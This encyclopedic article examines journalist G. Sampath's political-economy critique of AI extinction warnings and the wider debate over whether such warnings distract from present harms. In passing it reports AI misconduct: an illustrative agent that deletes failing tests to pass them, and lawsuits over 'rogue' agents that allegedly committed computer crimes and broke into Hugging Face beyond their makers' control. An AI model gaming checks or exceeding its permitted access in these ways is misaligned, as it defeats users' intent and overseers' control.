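# G. Sampath's critique of superintelligence and extinction warnings about AI

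## G. Sampath and the AI warnings of 2023

G. Sampath is an Indian journalist and satirist at the English-language daily The Hindu. He criticises warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day outthink humanity and wipe it out. Such warnings are older than today's AI systems, but two non-profits that campaign on large-scale risks brought them to a mass audience in the spring of 2023 with two short public documents. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the May statement. An argument soon followed over whether such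 warnings draw attention away from the damage AI already does and from the people who control it, and Sampath's critique is part of that argument.

### Career and published work

Sampath works in Delhi and is Social Affairs Editor of The Hindu. The latest dated record of him in that post is a podcast credit of 5 May 2026, which lists him as host of a programme on state election results. The credit appears in a list of episodes headed by The Hindu's *Is this the end of the road for the INDIA bloc?* (2026). An undated speaker's biography, the Bangalore Literature Festival's *G Sampath*, also lists him as Podcasts Editor. The May 2026 credit omits that post, so it is unclear whether he still holds it. Before joining The Hindu, he was Books Editor at the newspaper Daily News and Analysis and wrote a column for the business news site Livemint, according to Manthan, a forum for public talks.

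Manthan describes his subject as the social side of public policy, politics, culture and technology, and says he has also written about labour rights, welfare and caste conflict (caste is the hereditary ranking of social groups in India). A journalist with that beat could be expected to ask who will own any new machine and whose job it will change. Computer scientists who write about AI risk usually start with how the machine behaves.

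Much of his recent work is spoken. Sampath is one of several hosts of *In Focus*, The Hindu's podcast of interviews with specialists, which has run almost daily since 2020 and had reached 1,287 episodes, roughly 630 hours, by mid-May 2026. According to the episode notes, in November 2025 he presented episodes on the Bihar state election, the civil war in Sudan, the death sentence on the former Bangladeshi prime minister Sheikh Hasina, relations between the United States and China, and a Supreme Court opinion on the powers of state governors. Priscilla Jebaraj hosted an episode that month on AI tools for mental health, so the podcast's coverage of AI is not necessarily Sampath's work.

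One of his episodes comes close to the politics of AI. In September 2024 he hosted a discussion for The Hindu about a Brazilian ban that had put the country in conflict with Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X. The questions for the guest, a researcher at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project, included whether an American platform owner may openly back a political faction in another country, and whether a multinational can operate in a country without obeying its laws. These questions concern the owner of a technology and hardly touch the technology itself, though an interviewer's questions are a poor guide to his conclusions.

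He also writes "Allegedly", a satirical column that appears on Sundays, according to the festival. Most of his books are satirical too. *How to Make Enemies and Offend People* (2013) collects comic pieces that start with married life and move on to the wider world; Business Standard noted its dedication to free speech and the right to offend. *Autoplay* (2017) contains fourteen stories set in a near-future India under a Hindu nationalist republic. The opening story, in which androids and human clones live alongside the remaining humans, mystified Deccan Herald's reviewer. Other pieces include a six-page matrimonial advertisement and a property developer's plan for a Taj Mahal of public toilets. Sampath also edited *The Pleasure Principle*, which Blackwell's lists as an anthology of erotic fiction.

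None of this makes him an authority on machine learning. Satirists also exaggerate on purpose and often write in the voice of a person they are mocking, so a line from "Allegedly" about killer robots, or about the billionaires who fear them, may need interpreting before anyone can test it as a claim. This is less of a problem with his signed essays and reported pieces.

### The terms of the dispute

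Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they aren't considered superintelligent because they can only play chess. A superintelligent system would be better than the best people at physics, military planning, persuasion, running a company and writing the software for its own successor.

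An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. COVID-19 killed millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because societies recovered. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be one. Even without extinction, humanity's prospects would permanently collapse if people could never regain control of their future, for example under machines they could not switch off.

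Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. This follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. In a small program, the programmer can spot the deletion and undo it.

The best-known argument for extinction risk joins these three ideas in a sequence. Developers build a superintelligence but fail to align it, perhaps without noticing. The system then acts on goals that nobody intended, and it is too capable for people to stop. A critic can accept one step and reject the next, so each needs its own defence. Catastrophe is also possible without a failure of alignment, for example if someone uses an obedient AI to design a weapon.

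Present harms are the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products and worse working conditions. For example, a face recognition system may match a photograph to the wrong man, and the police then arrest him. The harm happens because the system made an error and the police trusted its output, and it does not depend on the system being clever.

Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape one another. Applied to AI, it examines who pays for a system, who profits and who has to adapt. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, by a writer for the American socialist magazine, describes an obedient artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the general abilities of a human worker, as the employee capitalists dream of, with no wages, no bathroom breaks and no prospect of a union. An engineer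 could count that machine as a success of alignment because it does what its owner wants, but that obedience is also what makes it a threat to the people whose jobs it takes. MacroScan's *Capitalist Trap for Scientific Advances* also discusses mass unemployment, citing the strike by Hollywood scriptwriters, and blames an economic system that takes up scientific advances without adequate discussion of their consequences.

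### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023. Its central request was that "all AI labs" immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation a developer uses to build a model from data, and GPT-4 was the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The letter itself gave no measure of "powerful". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors.

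Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, under the eye of outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the companies would not stop quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute also gave policymakers a list of longer-term work:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of auditing and certification
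- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks, to help people tell real material from synthetic
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The pause that the Future of Life Institute requested was narrower than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, the institute said it wanted neither a halt to all AI research nor a ban on products already on the market. It added that these answers were its own and did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

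The institute's main reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that no one, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asked whether machines should flood public debate with propaganda and untruth, whether people should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. A social affairs editor might raise the first two questions, and only the last two belong to the literature on superintelligence. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its references are also mixed, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* listed alongside a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, and another on ethical and social harms from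 such models.

The letter also objected to private control of AI, saying that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", although it is one of the two documents that critics most often accuse of ignoring the subject. It did not address ownership, and called for companies to pause and submit to auditors and regulators, after which the same companies would carry on.

The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. The best-known signatories included Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple; and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning. DT Next's *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence* singles out Musk and Wozniak. Bengio signed on 29 March, a week after the date on the letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement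 from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no explanation of how it would happen. Signatories only had to believe that the risk was large enough to deserve that priority.

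More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed the statement, by DT Next's count. They included the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed. Bengio signed this statement too, as did Geoffrey Hinton. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Anyone who explains the statement as a commercial manoeuvre has to account for the many signatories who had no AI company to promote.

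The statement did not call for any specific measure from governments or laboratories, such as a pause, a law, a new agency or a treaty. The Center for AI Safety said its purpose was to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that each worried expert would learn that the others were worried too. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders, as Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported. In the press release, Hendrycks went somewhat further and spoke of guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but he did not propose a specific rule.

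The brevity of the May statement made a broad coalition possible, but it also meant that signing required little commitment. A chief executive could sign it and keep training the company's next model without contradicting it, whereas accepting the pause letter would have meant stopping that work.

The sentence does not mention present harms, but in the press release the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the damage people were already feeling across the world, and Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Objections came at once. On 31 May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to gather power and wealth.

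The pause never happened. Popular Science noted when the extinction statement appeared that nobody had put the moratorium into effect, and the laboratories went on to train and sell systems far more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. That appeal has gathered 134,015 signatures.

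## What Sampath argues in The Hindu

Sampath set out his view of AI in *The politics of AI*, a column in The Hindu. The column is undated, but he cites advertising figures for 2017 and a spending forecast for 2021, so he wrote it between those years and cannot have been replying to the two public documents of 2023. He criticizes an older idea, the Singularity, a supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change the course of history. Sampath may have answered the later warnings elsewhere, but this column does not mention extinction. He argues directly, in the vocabulary of Marxist economics, and only the last sentence sounds like his satire.

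### Superintelligence and the cinema

Sampath begins with HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Agent Smith, the program that polices a simulated world in *The Matrix*. He complains that fantasies like these often hijack public discussion of AI and offer people a choice between immortality and slavery, a criticism he applies to optimists as well as pessimists.

Sampath does not accuse any company, institute or scientist of spreading the fantasy. He blames films, so he does not have to explain anyone's motives, as a critic who blames executives usually does. Elon Musk appears in the column only as a supporter of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. By the time James O'Sullivan wrote on the same theme in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for the magazine Noema, talk of superintelligence had reached boardrooms, lecture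 theatres and parliamentary hearings.

Sampath accepts that machine learning will keep overtaking people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis and face recognition. But he thinks a machine is unlikely to match people in every respect, because human intelligence depends on a living body that evolution has refined over millions of years and that technology cannot reproduce.

### From falling profits to free data

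The rest of the column is about money. Sampath quotes a forecast from the market research firm International Data Corporation that worldwide spending on AI would reach $57.6 billion by 2021. He writes that most of the investment comes from Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. He takes the scale of this investment as a sign that future profits depend on AI.

He explains why with a short history of capitalism since the 1970s, when profits fell. In his account, the owners of capital responded by moving money freely across borders, buying state assets cheaply and shifting work to places with lower wages. Workers' share of the proceeds shrank, so households had to borrow to keep spending. He says digital technology provided relief in the 1990s. His example is Uber, which lost huge sums of investors' money while its low fares disrupted local taxi markets around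 the world. Uber owned no cars and employed no drivers, but it owned data about customers and their journeys, and an algorithm for using it.

Economists disagree about much of this history, and Sampath notes that opinions differ on what caused the crisis of the 1970s. His claims about data don't depend on that history, so readers can consider questions such as who owns the record of a taxi ride without taking a view on the 1970s.

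Sampath then draws on Nick Srnicek's book *Platform Capitalism*. A platform is a business that places itself between groups of users, such as people searching the web and firms that want to advertise to them, and records their interactions. Srnicek compares platforms to oil rigs, with data as the oil. Sampath points out that Facebook and Google produce no news or programmes of their own, yet in 2017 they took a quarter of the world's advertising revenue and 60% of online advertising revenue.

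However, Sampath thinks advertising is only a stage. A platform with a steady supply of data can train algorithms on it and then sell AI services. These services, unlike search or social networking, charge the people who supplied the data for free. Sampath says they often border on rent-seeking, which means making money by controlling something rather than producing it.

Sampath also discusses Aadhaar, the Indian state's scheme that gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. He compares it to a single pipeline running through many oil rigs, and warns that whoever controls the flow of personal data could make money from it. Private companies are his main concern, but his worry could also apply to a government that controls the data.

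### Users as workers

Almost all the harms Sampath names are economic: data people aren't paid for, monopoly and lost jobs. He does not mention discrimination, and he cites face recognition, a standard example of a present harm, only as something machines do well. He expects AI to eliminate thousands of skilled service jobs, including those of paralegals, sales executives, drivers and radiologists. When machines replaced factory workers in the twentieth century, the service sector grew and hired people, but he sees no new sector about to do the same.

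He then connects the lost jobs to the unpaid data. Sampath counts anyone who writes a Facebook post or types a search as a producer, because that person creates new data. In Marxist terms, a machine is "dead labour", past work stored as capital, and it replaces the living labour of workers. Sampath grants that AI does this. But AI also needs a constant supply of new data from living people, so he argues that it cannot separate economic value from human labour. In his view, the people who produce the data deserve a share of the profits.

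Set out in order, with the links between the steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

1. Public discussion of AI often dwells on superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence is not an urgent worry, because AI cannot reproduce the bodily basis of human intelligence and so is unlikely to match people in every respect.
3. A few very large companies lead the investment in AI, and their future profits depend on it.
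4. These companies train AI on data that people produce without payment, and then charge for the results.
5. AI will eliminate skilled service jobs, and no new sector will create enough jobs to replace them.
6. AI will go on needing human data, so the people who supply it help to create its value.
7. Conclusion: citizens should turn their attention from superintelligence to data, make companies pay for it, and take political control of how companies collect and use it.

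### Whether intelligence needs a body

Sampath's case against superintelligence depends on his claim about the body, which he makes in a single sentence of the column. He may be right that no machine will reproduce a human mind, but superintelligence is defined by ability, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without a body or feelings. Sampath would need to show that some important ability, such as planning a military campaign or writing software, requires a living body, and he offers no example.

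He also sets a higher standard for machine intelligence than the argument for extinction risk requires. A machine that could not taste soup or comfort a child would not match people "in all respects", but it could still be better than anyone at breaking into computer networks.

His forecast of progress in separate fields now looks wrong. In the spring of 2025 people used ChatGPT, which began as a text program, to post huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. General-purpose models now write software, discuss symptoms and draft contracts. This makes it much harder to dismiss superintelligence on the ground that machines master only one field at a time, though it does not prove that superintelligence is coming.

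### Present dangers and later ones

Sampath writes that the Singularity is not what humanity needs to worry about "right now". He does not make the mistake of arguing that a present harm rules out a later one. His doubts about the Singularity rest on the argument from the body. He would have no reason to change his views on unpaid data if superintelligence turned out to be possible.

His order of priorities is harder to defend. Even if superintelligence is unlikely and decades away, it could deserve attention now, because preparation may also take decades and a small chance of human extinction may justify more effort than a large chance of a smaller loss. Sampath does not estimate either the likelihood of superintelligence or the time needed to prepare. He also gives no evidence for his claim that talk of superintelligence "hijacks" discussion and takes attention away from data ownership.

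Sampath ends the column by describing people as "hyper-connected sheep" on "(plat)farms", well fed and entertained while AI harvests their digital wool. He says most of humanity risks this fate even without superintelligence. The image resembles the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines farm humans for energy, so he ends close to the fantasy he rejected at the start. In his version, though, someone has trained the machines to maximise the wool they harvest, and they have no goals of their own.

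This makes his disagreement with people who worry about existential risk narrower than it first appears. If people could never leave the farm, AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would have caused a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Sampath does not say the condition would be permanent. He expects people to end up in it unless citizens take political control of data, which implies that they still can.

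### The argument from motive

Critics of extinction warnings often say that AI companies issue them for gain. Sampath does not make this argument in the column, but a later article in The Hindu, from about November 2023, quotes Anupam Guha making it. Nothing connects that article with Sampath except the newspaper. Guha, who teaches at the policy studies centre of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, said that much AI "doomerism" is a well-crafted tactic. In his view, companies stir up irrational fears so that they can present themselves as the only people who understand the technology and should therefore write the rules. Guha also called the dispute a classic case of labour against capital, which is close enough to Sampath's outlook that readers could confuse the two men.

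In the same article, Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, drew on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes to argue that frightened people are easier to govern and more inclined to listen to anyone who offers to save them.

A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check a warning, but it does not make the warning false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but a customer's wiring may still be dangerous. The same suspicion would apply to some of the critics, since Hugging Face distributes AI models and has a stake in how strictly governments regulate them.

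A case from September 2026 shows how little can be learned about an AI warning from the possible motives behind it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A company in that position might want its product to seem immensely powerful, but it is harder to see what it gains when an employee tells investors that it does not know how to control what it is building.

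Others give similar estimates. Axios noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. The Center for AI Safety says the coalition behind the extinction statement included philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists. Profit is therefore a poor explanation for the warning as a whole.

Guha's practical conclusion is stronger than his account of motives. He objects that companies such as Google and Microsoft sit on the panels that draft laws for their own industry, and he wants the public to have a say. That objection stands even if every executive is sincere and the danger is real, because the companies would still have an interest in the rules they help write. Sampath, who calls for political control of data, also wants the companies to have less power, and his argument doesn't depend on the extinction warnings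 being false either.

### Whether payment for data would be enough

Sampath's remedy is a new system of data ownership under which private companies pay to use personal data for commercial gain. He does not say who would set the price, how a company would trace one person's contribution to an algorithm, or whether the money would go to individuals or to a public fund.

Even a generous scheme of payments for data would not compensate people according to how much work they lose, because a paralegal who loses a salary to AI may have produced no more data than a neighbour who keeps a job. Sampath names labour protection as one of the two issues citizens must consider, but he proposes no rule on dismissal, retraining or working conditions. He treats it as part of dividing the profits from data more fairly.

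A second gap is that users could receive a monthly cheque from a platform and still have no say in what it trains its algorithms to do. In the column's last sentence, Sampath calls for political control over how companies collect and use data, which goes well beyond compensation. That larger demand follows more naturally from his fear of people being farmed like sheep, because paying them would not end the farming.

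Sampath's claim that AI will always need human data is also too broad. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Chess allows this kind of training because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but forecasting taxi demand still requires records of real journeys. Even where human data are essential, one person's share may be worth very little, because millions of others can supply something similar. This weakens each user's bargaining power and strengthens Sampath's case for political action over leaving people to negotiate alone.

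### Generative AI and the podcast

Sampath discussed AI and work again on 10 April 2025, in an episode of the *In Focus* podcast called "What does Generative AI mean for the working classes?" His guest was Jason Resnikoff, a historian at the University of Groningen. A wave of imitation Studio Ghibli pictures prompted the episode, and The Hindu's episode notes contrast the skill and hard labour of the studio's hand-drawn originals with the ease of making copies.

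The notes only list questions for the guest, but these include topics missing from the column. One question is whether generative AI continues the long history of automation and deskilling, in which employers replace skilled work with simpler tasks that more people can do. Another is whether it helps employers watch their workers. The column dealt with people who lose their jobs and users who give away data, whereas deskilling and surveillance also affect people who stay in work. The notes do not mention superintelligence.

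By then his podcasts were also treating personal data as a more political matter. In the column he worried that whoever controlled Aadhaar could make money from it. On 31 March 2025 he interviewed the human rights activist Usha Ramanathan about a plan to link Aadhaar to voters' identity cards, and The Hindu's notes listed voter profiling and selective disenfranchisement among the concerns. Three weeks later he hosted an episode on an income tax bill that, according to tax experts, would let the state claim complete access to a person's digital life on the mere suspicion of tax evasion. Neither episode was about AI, but both dealt with the danger of what the state might do to citizens with data it owned.

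## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Sampath blamed films for drawing discussion of AI towards superintelligence. In the spring of 2023, several AI researchers made a similar complaint about the scientists and company heads who had signed public warnings. The dispute is over their claim that extinction warnings draw attention or regulation away from present harms (the distraction claim).

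### The objection in 2023

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the language-model paper cited in the pause letter, objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some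 of us don't have".

In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by urging people to focus on today's problems. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to own it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

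Some researchers who took the risk of extinction seriously, including Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people should talk about present harms too.

The distraction claim combines three claims, about what the public worries about, what governments regulate and whose interests the warnings serve. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and all three need evidence that the warnings are the cause. For instance, investment in AI grew as the warnings spread, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

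### What the public worries about

The best test of public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

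Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second experiment also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened, because the researchers had realised that "capability" might blur likelihood and impact.

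The main effects of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each scale, were:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

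An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. In the first study they also made it seem more capable of immediate harm, whereas a distraction effect would have made it seem less so.

Only the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks supports the critics. It only just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against 0.05), but the larger third study found no such drop. Participants in that study also generally rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate risks than existential ones.

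These experiments don't test how distraction would probably happen in a newsroom or a legislature, where editors and committee chairs have to choose between subjects. A front page has limited space, so a story about extinction may displace one about a wrongful arrest. By contrast, the questionnaire asked everybody about immediate risks, including people who had just read about extinction, and they could rate one danger highly without rating another lower. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, interprets the result in much the same way, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise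 and regulatory attention.

Among experts, extinction has not displaced other worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three kinds of AI risk most concerned them over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% chose them. Centralisation of power followed at 23.5%, then disinformation at 22.1%. The five-year horizon probably favours nearer dangers.

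By the midterm elections of November 2026, American voters had heard extinction warnings for more than three years, but their anger was about the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that this opposition helped shape key races. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and voters went against the data centres in 40 of them. People can also resent data centres and fear extinction at the same time. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that companies had underestimated public hatred of data centres and of unrequested AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

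### What governments regulate

Extinction warnings won the attention of governments in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, points out that the question reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. But policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, according to an article from Brookings, an American think tank, which approved of the change for the time being. By then, a committee of Britain's House of Lords had warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

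American states pass most of the country's AI law, and figures from 2025 do not suggest that attention to extinction blocked their other AI bills. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) tracked 1,071 AI bills in that year's sessions. In the same week that Scott Wiener, a California senator, revived a bill on the most advanced models, MultiState reported new laws against deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) in Rhode Island, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Even so, more such laws might have passed without extinction warnings.

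On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They cite present harms, alleging that the chatbot assists with violence or suicide or fails to discourage it, gives dangerous medical advice, feeds delusions, and collects children's data without proper consent. The suits rely on ordinary law against unfair and deceptive trade practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*), so the attorneys general did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law.

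By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

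Courts are therefore already hearing cases about present harms, while the rules against catastrophe are still drafts. A critic could fairly answer that the states are using old consumer law after people have been hurt, and that the most ambitious bills being drafted in Congress concern frontier models. But Congress has been slow with AI law in general. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

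The suits also make it harder to sort harms into present and future ones. Alongside suicide and bad medical advice, the states complain of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests its agents. The states cite OpenAI's admission that in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she accused the pause letter's supporters of ignoring active harms. California sued over the break-in on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems and calls the attack a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without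 proper oversight. This argument resembles that of Gebru and her co-authors, but it concerns an AI system that escaped its makers' control.

A law against catastrophe could directly damage protection from present harms if Congress passed weak rules for frontier models and, in the same bill, overrode the states' stronger laws, a step known as pre-emption. This was a real possibility in June 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act combined measures on catastrophic risk with pre-emption of state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

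In September, two groups that warn of extinction, the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, signed a joint letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding standards and told Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The letter gives the critics a little support, though, because it makes standards for advanced AI the minimum and includes extra protection for children who use chatbots only in a list of other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

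The American evidence is a poor guide to India, where Sampath's readers live. A country that buys its AI from abroad has little say over how a Californian laboratory trains a model, but much more over how its own police or welfare offices use one. Its regulators could therefore lose more than American regulators do by spending time on extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related argument about poorer countries in general, citing the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before today's chatbots existed. That is a good reason for such countries to set different priorities, but it is not evidence that any Indian rule failed because officials were thinking about extinction.

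### Whose interests the warnings serve

The Indian outlet The Wire Science published the plainest version of the argument from self-interest, which is that a company gives up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by repairing the harm it is already doing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* proposed a test of industry leaders' sincerity. If they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

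None of the executives stopped, but that is too strict a test of sincerity. An executive may sincerely fear AI and still keep developing it, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories as being in that position.

The companies' later conduct is stronger evidence against them. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, they spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation", then backed away from their promises once the politics changed. The AI Now Institute (2025) also argues that artificial general intelligence has become a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. A firm can use such a goal to excuse almost any present harm.

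On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published their own open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was milder than the request described in a Deseret News opinion piece (2026), which was for a slowdown until people can be sure of controlling the models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models and including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 12 August there were 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

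Hundreds of anonymous signatures are hard to explain as marketing, since people who hide their names gain no publicity and presumably fear repercussions. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which thezvi noted with approval in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing it was easy, because developing the tools for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. So although the letter is good evidence that many employees are worried, it is weak evidence of what their employers would accept.

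Campaign spending is better evidence, because companies and their investors had to pay for it. Two rival networks of super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. According to Gage, Leading the Future received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the same from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The group promised abundance, warned that regulation helps China, and wanted a single federal law to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. People who stood to gain a great deal from weak regulation thus campaigned for it without relying on fear of extinction.

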